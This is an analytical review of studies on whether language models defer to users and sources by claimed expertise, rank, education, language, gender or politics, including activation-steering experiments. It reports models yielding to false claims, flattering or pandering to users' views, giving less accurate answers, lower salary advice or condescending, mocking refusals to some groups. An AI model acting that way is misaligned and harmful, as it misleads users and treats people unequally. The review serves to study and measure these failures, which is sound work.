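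The experiment then paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The older model deferred in 74% to 78% of trials, regardless of its rank. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status. A simpler explanation is that different models disagree more often than two copies of one model, which often give nearly the same first rating. A model can defer only when its partner disagrees with it, so both models in a mixed pair have more chances to defer. This would explain why, without status labels, the newer model deferred as often as the older one (about 76% each). If capability were the reason, the newer model should have deferred less.

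A film review also has no exact correct rating. An agent that moves from 0.7 to 0.6 after seeing its partner's score has compromised, which is different from accepting a false claim, such as that antibiotics cure influenza.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had agents hold longer conversations in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to change the other's mind, and a judge model decided whether it had succeeded. In all six models, the persuader succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when it had the higher rank. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, success rose from 20.5% to 26.6%. The odds ratios range from about 1.1 to 1.5, and the largest is just below what test makers call moderate. Requests for unsafe content also succeeded 2.0 to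 3.7 points more often when they came from the higher-ranked agent.

Deference may explain only part of these gaps. The same model wrote both sides of each conversation, and it may argue more forcefully when playing a principal than when playing a teacher. To isolate deference, the researchers would have to replay identical arguments and change only the speaker's rank.

### Why the results differ

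*When Truth Is Overridden* and Mammen and colleagues probably disagree because the user claims expertise in the first study's main comparison, while somebody else holds it in the second. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested this directly by repeating every condition in the third person, so that "As a rookie in professional psychology, I believe" became a report of what a rookie believes. The table shows the change in yield rate, in percentage points, between beginners and advanced speakers.

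| Model | The user is speaking | Somebody else is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −2.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −3.5 | +10.6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 0.0 | +9.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.7 | +5.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +7.2 | +2.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Falcon 7B | −3.0 | −6.4 |

The paper concludes that models ignore expertise and supports this with measurements of their internal activity. Its third-person results, where the speaker is not the user, contradict that conclusion for the four "Instruct" models, which developers have trained to follow requests. In those results, these models yielded 6 to 11 points more to advanced speakers than to beginners.

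The difference lies mainly in how the models treated beginners. On average, the four models accepted a beginner's wrong answer 58% of the time when the beginner was the user, but only 35% of the time when the prompt reported the beginner's view. For advanced speakers, the figures were 56% and 44%. The models therefore appear to discount a beginner's opinion when it is reported to them, but not when the beginner is the user. Training that rewards agreement with users could produce this pattern, since it does not similarly reward agreement with third parties.

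Llama's third-person effect is also about the size that Mammen and colleagues found. Its accuracy on MedQA was 8.7 points lower when a physician endorsed a wrong answer than when a first-year student did. The two studies agree less well on Mistral. Its accuracy fell by 20 points just between the first-year student and the chief resident, while its yielding rose by 5.9 points in the other study. Grammatical person therefore explains why only one study found a gradient, but it doesn't explain how steep the gradient is.

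An experiment can easily confuse the effect of authority with that of the user's personal stake. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compares a prompt that says "I think the answer is this new option" with one in which the attending physician believes it. The second prompt adds authority but removes the user's stake, so the two changes could cancel out. A better comparison also includes a third party with no credentials. The prompts in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* include a friend who "thought the answer was" the wrong option, as well as the user, experts and reference works.

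The physicians in the study by Ping and colleagues speak in the first person, so grammatical person cannot explain that study's result. Part of the conflict with *When Truth Is Overridden* comes from the scale on which the effect is measured. The physician's odds ratio of 2.62 corresponds to a gap of four percentage points, between yield rates of 5% and 9%. *When Truth Is Overridden* treats gaps of about that size as negligible because its yield rates are around 60%. The conflict remains when both results are converted to odds. In the first-person trials of *When Truth Is Overridden*, the odds ratio between advanced users and beginners ranges from 0.72 for Falcon to 1.34 for Pythia, and it is below 1 in most models.

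Differences in wording better explain why the results conflict. *When Truth Is Overridden* kept the phrase "I believe the right answer is" at every level of expertise, and Seo and colleagues changed only one feature of a claim at a time. Both found that a user's expertise hardly matters. Ping and colleagues found a large effect, but they changed the source and certainty of the claim along with the role. Their medical student, who cites coursework, was far more persuasive than their nurse practitioner, who cites personal experience. This fits a model that responds to the source of a claim better than one that responds to professional rank.

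This is not proof, because the medical experiment also used different models and open-ended answers, and covered only one subject. A job title may be a stronger signal than a vague description such as "practitioner". Applying the crossed design described earlier to the same 500 questions would show how much of the 2.62 remains.

Other results also suggest that the form of a cue matters more than the rank it stands for. In the research-agent experiment, the gap between papers and posts was 23.5 points, compared with 14.8 between sources of high and low authority. In Barkett's study, the gap grew from 6 points to 35 when the prompts gave explicit roles and instructions instead of credentials alone.

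*When Truth Is Overridden* and the study by Mammen and colleagues both include versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the age of the models cannot be the main reason their results differ. Training may matter more. In the third-person trials, the four instruction-trained models all responded to expertise in the expected direction, while the other three showed little response or the reverse. This is only suggestive, because there were just seven models and they differ in many other ways.

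The evidence is mixed on whether larger models defer less to rank or expertise. Vijjini and colleagues found that a higher-ranked persuader's advantage fell from 6.1 points in the small version of Llama to 1.6 in the large one, from 4.7 to 1.8 for Qwen, and from 4.1 to 3.3 for Mistral. In the medical experiment, however, the largest model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had the highest odds ratio for physicians. It yielded less often than every model except GPT-OSS, but much of its yielding was to physicians. A model can therefore resist false claims better overall without treating users more equally.

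The available evidence on the newest models concerns their overall resistance to pressure. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested whether 20 model configurations would accept false claims about the contents of ten health records under five increasing levels of pressure. At one level, the prompt attributed the false claim to a clinical authority mentioned in the record. Larger models resisted better, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still gave in occasionally. Because the levels also differ in other ways, the results cannot show whether these models yield more to a senior doctor than to anyone else.

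The effect of timing is clearer because Ping and colleagues tested it with the same models, questions and roles. The table compares the odds ratios relative to a layperson.

| Role | Claim in the first message | Challenge after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.83 | 2.62 |
| Medical student | 1.91 | 2.19 |
| Nurse | 1.18 | 1.23 |

The physician's title had an effect both before and after the model had answered, but the effect was larger after. Timing alone therefore cannot explain why this study's results differ from those of *When Truth Is Overridden*, where the user's opinion came with the question. A large effect also does not require a late challenge, since the endorsements in Mammen and colleagues' prompts came with the question too.

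The models' written reasoning may help explain why some challenges make them yield more often. Ping and colleagues analysed two models in trials where the system prompt contained the verified answer. After a challenge, the models yielded less than 2% of the time when they devoted little of their reasoning to their own earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when they devoted more than 40% to it. A physician's title might prompt a model to reconsider its earlier answer. But the causation could also run the other way, if models look for faults in their earlier answer because they are about to yield. The analysis also does not separate the results by the user's role.

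The effect of timing also varies between models. When the claim came in the first message, Qwen3-235B-Thinking yielded to physicians in 0.11% of trials and to laypeople in 0.19%, or about 33 and 57 times in 30,000. When the challenge came after an answer, it yielded to physicians almost six times as often as to laypeople. An auditor who tested only first messages would have found no sign that this model favours physicians.

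## Studies of education, language, gender, nationality and politics

Experiments on users' education, language, gender, nationality and politics seldom measure deference itself. Suppose two users ask whether antibiotics cure influenza. A model could treat them unequally in three ways:

- It yields when one of them insists that antibiotics do, but holds firm with the other.
- It gives one of them a less accurate answer, although neither has claimed anything.
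- It gives one of them a colder or more hesitant reply, or refuses to answer.

A model can show any of these behaviours without the others, but researchers often report them together as bias or sycophancy. Ye and colleagues found that the word "sycophancy" is applied to several different behaviours. Most studies that vary these user cues measured accuracy, tone or approval. Two tested how models respond to factual answers that users propose, and only one of those compared different kinds of users.

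### Accuracy and refusals

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They reported that the models endorsed more misconceptions when a biography described the user as "very uneducated" than when it said "very educated". The users didn't state any beliefs about the questions, so this was a difference in accuracy, although the models may have been guessing what a user with that biography would believe.

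Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that Perez and colleagues did not test public models or report results without a biography. Their own study did both, using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and added 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than without a biography.

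Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but shared the same hobbies and other details. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
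| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the highly educated one, but the same difference in education lowered its accuracy for the Iranian by 25.5 points. GPT-4 showed no meaningful difference.

Education does not explain Llama's results, because it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. All four biographies lowered its accuracy by 12 to 23 points. But with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, it scored 89% to 91%, about the same as with no biography. The wording of the generated biographies therefore probably explains much of the drop. A researcher who compared each user only with the no-biography condition would have mistaken the drop for bias against all four users.

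Claude declined to choose an answer for less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography, an odds ratio of about 3.3. Neither trait had this effect alone. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated foreign users no more often than they did without a biography. The accuracy figures count refusals as incorrect, so refusals may explain part of Claude's drop in accuracy for the less educated Iranian.

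All three models are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on their successors. The closest later test, in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), gave Llama 3.3 70B TruthfulQA questions under 18 user identities. The model's answers still changed with the identity, even though a separate test found that its underlying knowledge was stable.

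A user's English can affect a reply even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for help with writing, most of which any chatbot user might make, and had a model translate the Chinese ones into English at different levels of fluency. They scored the quality of replies from 34 open-weight models on a five-point scale. Each one-step improvement in an aspect of the request's English, rated on a four-step scale, was associated with a reply scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they did mirror poor organisation and limited vocabulary.

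Part of this gap is probably due to missing information. Requests at the lowest level of the content aspect were vague and had few details. The judge model scored each reply using a good translation of the original request, so a reply could lose points for omitting something that the weaker version didn't make clear. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

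### When the model grades the user's answer

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of personas on three tasks. In the first, they told four models to take on a persona, such as "You are a female", and answer 1,800 multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were significant, and two remained significant after correction.

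Chance alone would normally produce about 36 significant results in 720 tests at the 5% level, so five is surprisingly few. This is probably because the tests were insensitive. Each covered only 100 questions, and McNemar's test, in its exact or corrected form, cannot reach significance unless at least six answers differ between the two personas. The personas had no large effect on scores, but the tests could have missed small ones. The persona was also given to the model, not the user, so this task did not test how a model treats different users.

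In the grading task, the persona belonged to the user, who stated a sex, gave an answer to one of the same questions and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often than the man's, including when the answer was wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of models or for testing right and wrong answers separately, but the consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation.

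Grading is closer to deference than answering a neutral question, because the model has to accept or reject the user's answer. If it accepts a wrong answer that it would not have chosen itself, it has yielded. Both users also give the same answer, so only the cue differs. Grading differs from an ordinary challenge mainly in that the user asks for a verdict without arguing, so the yield rate could be higher or lower under pressure.

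However, the rise in bias between the two tasks has more than one possible cause, because the persona moved from the model to the user when the task changed. A fairer comparison would give the user's sex in both tasks.

The differences were most pronounced in the third task, in which the user was applying for a job in Denver and asked what salary to request. Sorokovikova and colleagues repeated the question 30 times for each combination of persona, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men, and usually suggested lower salaries to refugees than to expatriates or migrants.

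This is unequal advice rather than deference, because the users made no claim for the model to defer to. The gap also ran in the opposite direction from the one in the grading results, where women's answers fared better. An auditor therefore cannot use a gap in one outcome to predict even the direction of a gap in another.

### Stored profiles and real conversations

Most of these experiments give the model the user's identity in a sentence or a short biography. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models either a student's conversations or a profile based on them, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as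 sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user was at fault.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

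These large increases in approval may have little to do with who the user was. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Unrelated, machine-written conversations also raised the approval rate, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, and Jain and colleagues left those cases out.

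Jain and colleagues found that gender and political views had no significant effect on how much the context changed the replies, and they conclude that the presence and type of context matter more than the information about the user. They have too little data to support that conclusion for gender and politics. Their regression allows the effect of gender to depend on politics, so its main gender term compares men with others only among participants who were not liberal, a group of 13 men and eight others.

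Suppose the rate of sycophantic replies varied between students with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). The estimated gender difference would then have a standard error of about 6.7 points and a 95% interval of about 13 points either side. The difference would have to be about 19 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The medical experiment by Ping and colleagues found a gap of four points between physicians and laypeople. Detecting a gap that small would take about 220 people in each group, however many replies each person's profile generated.

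Strictly, the changes in the table also describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression has separate terms for gender and politics. The average over all 38 might differ.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, reached a different result with conflicts from the same forum. They attached invented personas to the questions, without telling the models how to use them, and had a judge compare each reply with the reply to the same question without a persona. Across nine models, the judge found the reply with a persona more emotionally validating in 63.8% of pairs. But on whether the user was responsible, the split was 50.3%, almost exactly the 50% expected if personas had no effect. The instruction to personalise may therefore account for much of the increase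 that Jain and colleagues found, although the two studies also used different models and measures.

The effect of a persona depended on the task. When users asked for personal advice, a persona made most models more willing to question the user's framing of the problem, and replies with a persona were the more accepting ones in only 26.8% of pairs. In debates, a persona made the models more open to the user's opinion. When Kelley and Riedl gave Qwen3 235B only the user's demographic details, its reply to a disagreeing user was the more open one in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 50.0% when they added irrelevant neutral text.

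Kelley and Riedl found that a user's challenge affected yielding on factual questions, but adding a persona did not systematically increase it. This is the most direct evidence on whether demographic cues affect yielding, but it concerns personas in general. Kelley and Riedl drew each persona's age, gender, education and other traits at random, so if a model yielded more to educated users and less to uneducated ones, the average could still show no effect.

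A stored profile can also contain the user's opinions, and these should be the same in any two profiles being compared. *PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as inappropriate influence from stored beliefs or from attributes such as identity. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) adds that a remembered statement can affect a later reply even if the new request doesn't mention it. If one profile lists the user as a physician and another records the belief that antibiotics cure influenza, a difference in replies might come from the opinion alone.

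### Political views

Politics has the largest effects when simulated users argue. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of political user, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones. These users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. *AI Pandering* reports that the effect was strongest with extreme and confrontational users.

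The users hold different views, some of them right, so the convergence rates do not measure yielding to false claims. The centrist believes vaccines are broadly safe, while the populist believes regulators are financially compromised. A chatbot that followed the evidence would agree with the centrist more often. One measure of agreement also depended on the simulated users' judgment. They ended a conversation with one codeword if they thought they had persuaded the chatbot and another if they thought they never would.

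Bisbee and colleagues also compared how confidently the chatbots stated identical facts to different users, which is a better test, and again found differences. But the users had made different arguments by then, so the chatbots may have been responding to those arguments rather than to the users' politics. Having both users make the same arguments would separate these two explanations.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) avoided some of this problem by storing political statements in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asking eight questions on other topics. The answers still varied with the user's inferred politics. When nothing was stored, the answers most resembled those given to left-leaning users, so here too the prompt without a cue was not neutral.

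Jain and colleagues also had students rate political explanations. Seeing a student's conversations led the model to reflect that student's views more closely only when it could infer those views. The increase was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when its inference was very accurate. This helps to reconcile the studies, because Bisbee and colleagues' users argued about politics throughout, while many of the students had revealed little about their political views.

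### Tone

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English. For highly educated users, the figure was less than 1%.

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, looked for subtler differences. They sent 30 requests for career advice from each of eight users to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The users differed in age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused anyone. The study used the same version of GPT-4 as Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who had hardly seen it refuse either, so this result does not show that refusals have become more equal since 2024.

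The paper's main finding is that GPT-4 used hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often with younger men than with older American-born women. The averages were 0.73 and 0.77 for the two groups of younger men and 0.40 for the women. The paper describes these as rates per 100 words, but every average is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so they appear to be counts per reply. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 replies to one group of younger men, 23 in 30 replies to the other, and 12 in 30 replies to the women.

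That difference is small, and Amiri-Margavi and colleagues selected it from 28 pairs of users for each measure and model, without correcting for the number of tests. They call the work exploratory. A comparison using all eight groups is more reliable. By the same reading of the figures, GPT-4 used 81 hedging words in 120 replies to younger users and 57 in 120 replies to older ones, but 73 with men and 65 with women, so any real effect probably concerns age more than gender. If hedging words occurred independently, even the age gap would arise by chance about one time in 25.

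### What an item-by-item analysis could add

None of these studies tested whether the gap it found was concentrated on particular questions after accounting for the general difference between users, though several collected data that would allow such a test.

| Study | Analysis | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Mantel-Haenszel test of refusals, with each question as a stratum, then a comparison of topics | Whether Claude's extra refusals are concentrated on certain topics |
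| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Logistic regression on the grading task, with terms for sex, subject and whether the answer is right | Whether models favour women's answers in every subject |
| Jain and colleagues | Mixed logistic model in which the profile's effect varies by conflict | Whether profiles increase approval in all ten conflicts or only a few |
| Kelley and Riedl | Logistic regression with each persona's traits as user cues | Whether education or gender affects yielding on factual questions |
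| Zhou and colleagues | Ordered logistic regression comparing versions of the same request | Which requests suffer most from weak English |
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | Regression of hedging counts on age, gender, birthplace and request | Whether a few requests produce the age gap |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Regression of stated confidence on user, fact and their combination | Which facts the chatbots state less firmly to some users |

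The analysis would test an observation by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that Claude refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy, weapons and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found these topics by reading the replies, so some may only have looked unusual. Four runs per question are too few to judge single questions, but a researcher could instead test the almost 40 categories of questions in TruthfulQA.

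They also split TruthfulQA into questions written to exploit a model's weaknesses and all other questions. GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users only on the questions written to exploit weaknesses. This suggests that the effect depends on the type of question but does not establish it, because one gap can be significant and the other not even if they are nearly equal. Logistic regression could test directly whether the gaps differ.

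The grading data come closest to what a test of unequal deference needs. The answers that the models gave without a persona show which questions each model gets right by itself, so a researcher could keep only the wrong answers to those questions. In an invented example, a model accepts 90 wrong answers from the woman but not the man, and 60 from the man but not the woman, an odds ratio of 1.5. If 50 of the 90 and 20 of the 60 are in three subjects, the odds ratio is 2.5 in those subjects and 1 in the other fifteen, so the overall figure would not be correct for any of the 18 subjects. One reply per user and question is too few to identify which individual questions get unequal deference.

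The other data sets have gaps that a new analysis could not fill. Zhou and colleagues drew 5,000 requests at random from 190,911, which included at most 14 versions of each original, so most of the requests they tested had no other version in the sample to compare with. Sampling whole sets of versions would fix this. Kelley and Riedl scored many replies only relative to a reply without a persona, and would have to score each reply on its own to compare one user with another. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* has only eight questions, too few to tell whether a result reflects a general pattern or an unusual question.

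## What happens inside the model

Yield rates show whether a user's title changes a model's answers, but not how. With open-weight models, researchers can also record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, change them, and see whether the answer changes.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations.

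To find out how expertise affects the activations, researchers run prompts that mention an expert and similar prompts that mention a novice. They average the activations for each set, then subtract the novice average from the expert average to get what is called a direction. For example, if each token had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for the expert prompts and (3, 2) for the novice prompts, the direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

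Adding a direction to the activations for a prompt without an expert tests whether it can make the model yield. Removing it from a prompt with an expert tests whether yielding depends on it. The formula for removal is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and h·v is how far the activation extends along that direction. In the example, v is (1, 0), so an activation of (4, 7) becomes (0, 7).

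A weaker method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the user from the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes that predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations, without any language model, reached 92% to 98%, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show that the model had inferred these traits. Information in the activations may also have no effect on the reply. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe could identify the gender of the name at the end of a message up to 72% of the time, but the name did not affect the model's output. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining probes with interventions.

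Interventions can also mislead, because adding a large enough vector to a model's activations can change its answer without reproducing the process that normally leads to that answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied two directions that changed models' answers on language tasks. The vectors added along these directions were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs in the models, and vectors of normal size had little effect.

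### Do models represent a user's expertise?

*When Truth Is Overridden* found that users' claimed expertise had little effect on whether models yielded to them, and concluded that models do not represent this expertise internally. Its evidence for this conclusion is the cosine similarity between final-layer activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Activations for users who claimed beginner, intermediate or advanced expertise had similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with each other, and −0.96 to −0.998 with activations for users who gave only an opinion.

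This evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers probably measured each group's position from the average of all the groups, since the values are so close to −1. If one group is very different from the rest, the others all lie on the opposite side of that average and look alike. The opinion-only prompts were probably the different group, because they lacked the sentence about the user's background. The result would then show that including such a sentence matters more than its content, but not that the content has no effect.

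Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found evidence that small models represent users' expertise. They used sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" to find a direction in the models' activations. When users asked a work-related question, mentioning a relevant job moved the activations further along this direction than mentioning an unrelated one, for nearly every profession. Subtracting the direction from Llama 3 8B's activations in a hiring task reduced the share of candidates the model would hire from 95% to 41%.

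Mammen and colleagues built an expertise direction without naming anyone's job. They wrote correct answers to the same questions in different styles, describing CRISPR in one as a "genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system" and in another as like find-and-replace in a Word document. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activations for the novice style from those for the expert style. Removing it from the middle layers brought accuracy back towards normal when a "Board-Certified Physician" endorsed a wrong answer. Adding it made endorsements from less expert people more persuasive.

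This suggests that an expert's writing style and title affect the model in partly the same way. But expert answers are also more formal and detailed. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, or whether the altered models still benefited from a physician's correct endorsements.

Whether a claim was in the first or third person had a clearer internal effect than the user's level of expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, first-person and third-person claims had similar effects on Llama's activations until about layer 24. In later layers, "I believe" moved the predicted answers much further from those the model gave without an opinion. Across the seven models, first-person claims made the models yield more often than third-person ones, by an average of 13.6 percentage points. The final-layer measure partly repeats this result, because it is calculated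 from the model's predicted output, but it also shows that the difference arises late in the process.

The researchers also copied Llama's activations from prompts without an opinion into prompts with one, which reduced yielding by 36%. This is limited evidence about the cause of yielding, because they copied the activations at the last layer, where the answer is almost complete.

### Verified sources and self-described experts

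In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared an outside source with a user who claims expertise. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. In one version, a note before the question said "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave the wrong option. In another, the user wrote after the question, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", and gave the same wrong option.

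The table shows how often the source's note overturned a correct answer. The last column gives the rise in wrong answers caused by the user divided by the rise caused by the source.

| Model | Correct answers overturned by the source | User's effect relative to the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 0.01 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 0.75 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 0.26 |
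| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | No rise with the user |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | No rise with either |

The figure for OLMo-3.1 is hard to interpret because, without any note, the model got 53% of the questions wrong, about what guessing between two options would give. Many of its correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

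More authoritative wording generally had a larger effect. Gemma-4 answered incorrectly about 13% of the time when "one source" suggested what the answer might be, and 67% of the time when a verified source stated it.

The source's and user's claims also differ in certainty and position. The user's "pretty sure" is weaker than the source's "verified", which probably reduced the user's influence. Position probably increased it, since *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of a prompt to the end raised yielding by up to 9.9 points. Part of the gap may also be warranted, because a verified claim is better evidence.

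### Removing one direction at a time

To test whether the two cues work the same way inside the model, Kumar and Chopra built a direction for each by comparing prompts with and without the cue. They then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. As a control, they removed an "assistant" direction, the difference between the model's activations when it plays its usual role and when it plays other characters. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of wrong answers.

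| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
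| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

Qwen3.5 shows the clearest separation between the two directions. Before any removal, it followed the source about 87% of the time and the user about 59%. Removing the source direction divided the odds of following the source by more than 30 and the odds of following the user by about 2. Removing the user direction divided the odds of following the source by about 2 and the odds of following the user by about 7.

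Kumar and Chopra also count GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1 as successes, but each shows only half of the pattern clearly. In GPT-OSS, removing the user direction lowered agreement with the user by more percentage points than agreement with the source. But the odds of following the source fell more, by a factor of 3.4 compared with 2.4 for the user. The two comparisons differ because the model followed the source about 96% of the time before the removal. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

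The separation failed in OLMo-2. Removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source slightly more than removing the source direction did, so the effect may be unrelated to sources. Removing the user direction did not change agreement with the user. Kumar and Chopra exclude OLMo-2 from their conclusion. They did not run the test on Gemma-4, because its fitted direction showed whether the prompt contained an endorsement but did not reliably control the answer. Adding the direction overturned 10.6% of correct answers in one run and 1.7% in a repeat run.

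The source and user directions were also very similar, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.995 at the layers used for these tests. In GPT-OSS the cosine was 0.995, so removing the user direction also removes about 90% of the length of the average shift that the source's note causes. Yet agreement with the source fell by only 9.4 points. If this result is right, the small remaining part of the shift must account for most of the source's influence. Kumar and Chopra suggest something similar, but they did not test the remaining part separately. Their result also weakens the argument in *When Truth Is Overridden*, since the two cues had different effects despite similarities in the same range.

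A second test gives stronger support. Kumar and Chopra calculated the difference between the two cues' effects on the activations, removed the part that both cues shared, and added the rest to new prompts. They based the size of the addition on the measured difference, which reduces the concern that the vectors were unnaturally large. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, shifting source prompts towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement. Shifting user prompts towards the source raised agreement with the user. Both effects held across three wordings and whether the cue came before or after the question.

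Those three wordings also show that much of the original gap came from phrasing. In GPT-OSS, the gap between source and user was 86.5 points with ordinary sentences like those in the main experiment, but 38.9 points when the prompt gave the speaker's identity in a labelled field and both speakers made the claim in identical words.

### Shared parts and separate parts

Deference to users and deference to sources also have much in common. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* looked for the weights, or fixed parameters, that contribute to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B yielding to users. Setting 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero made the models yield to users less often, with little effect on their other abilities. But it also made them less responsive to experts, reference works and software tools, even when those sources were right. When a second search used only claims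 from such sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same as in the first. By comparison, repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%.

These results fit with those of Kumar and Chopra if models have a general response to endorsements and smaller responses to particular speakers. Kumar and Chopra found some evidence for a general response when they built a direction from prompts with and without a source's endorsement, then added it in conversations where a user kept repeating a false assumption. The share of conversations in which the model eventually gave in rose from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. But in a sample conversation, the altered GPT-OSS fell into repetitive loops, so some of the increase may reflect a breakdown rather than deference. A weaker version of the same change lowered GPT-OSS's rate to 25%.

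For each medical question, Joswin and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations with and without a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. Adding that difference to the model's activations on the same question reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%, no more than adding a random direction. The researchers conclude that the effect of authority is tied to the content of each question.

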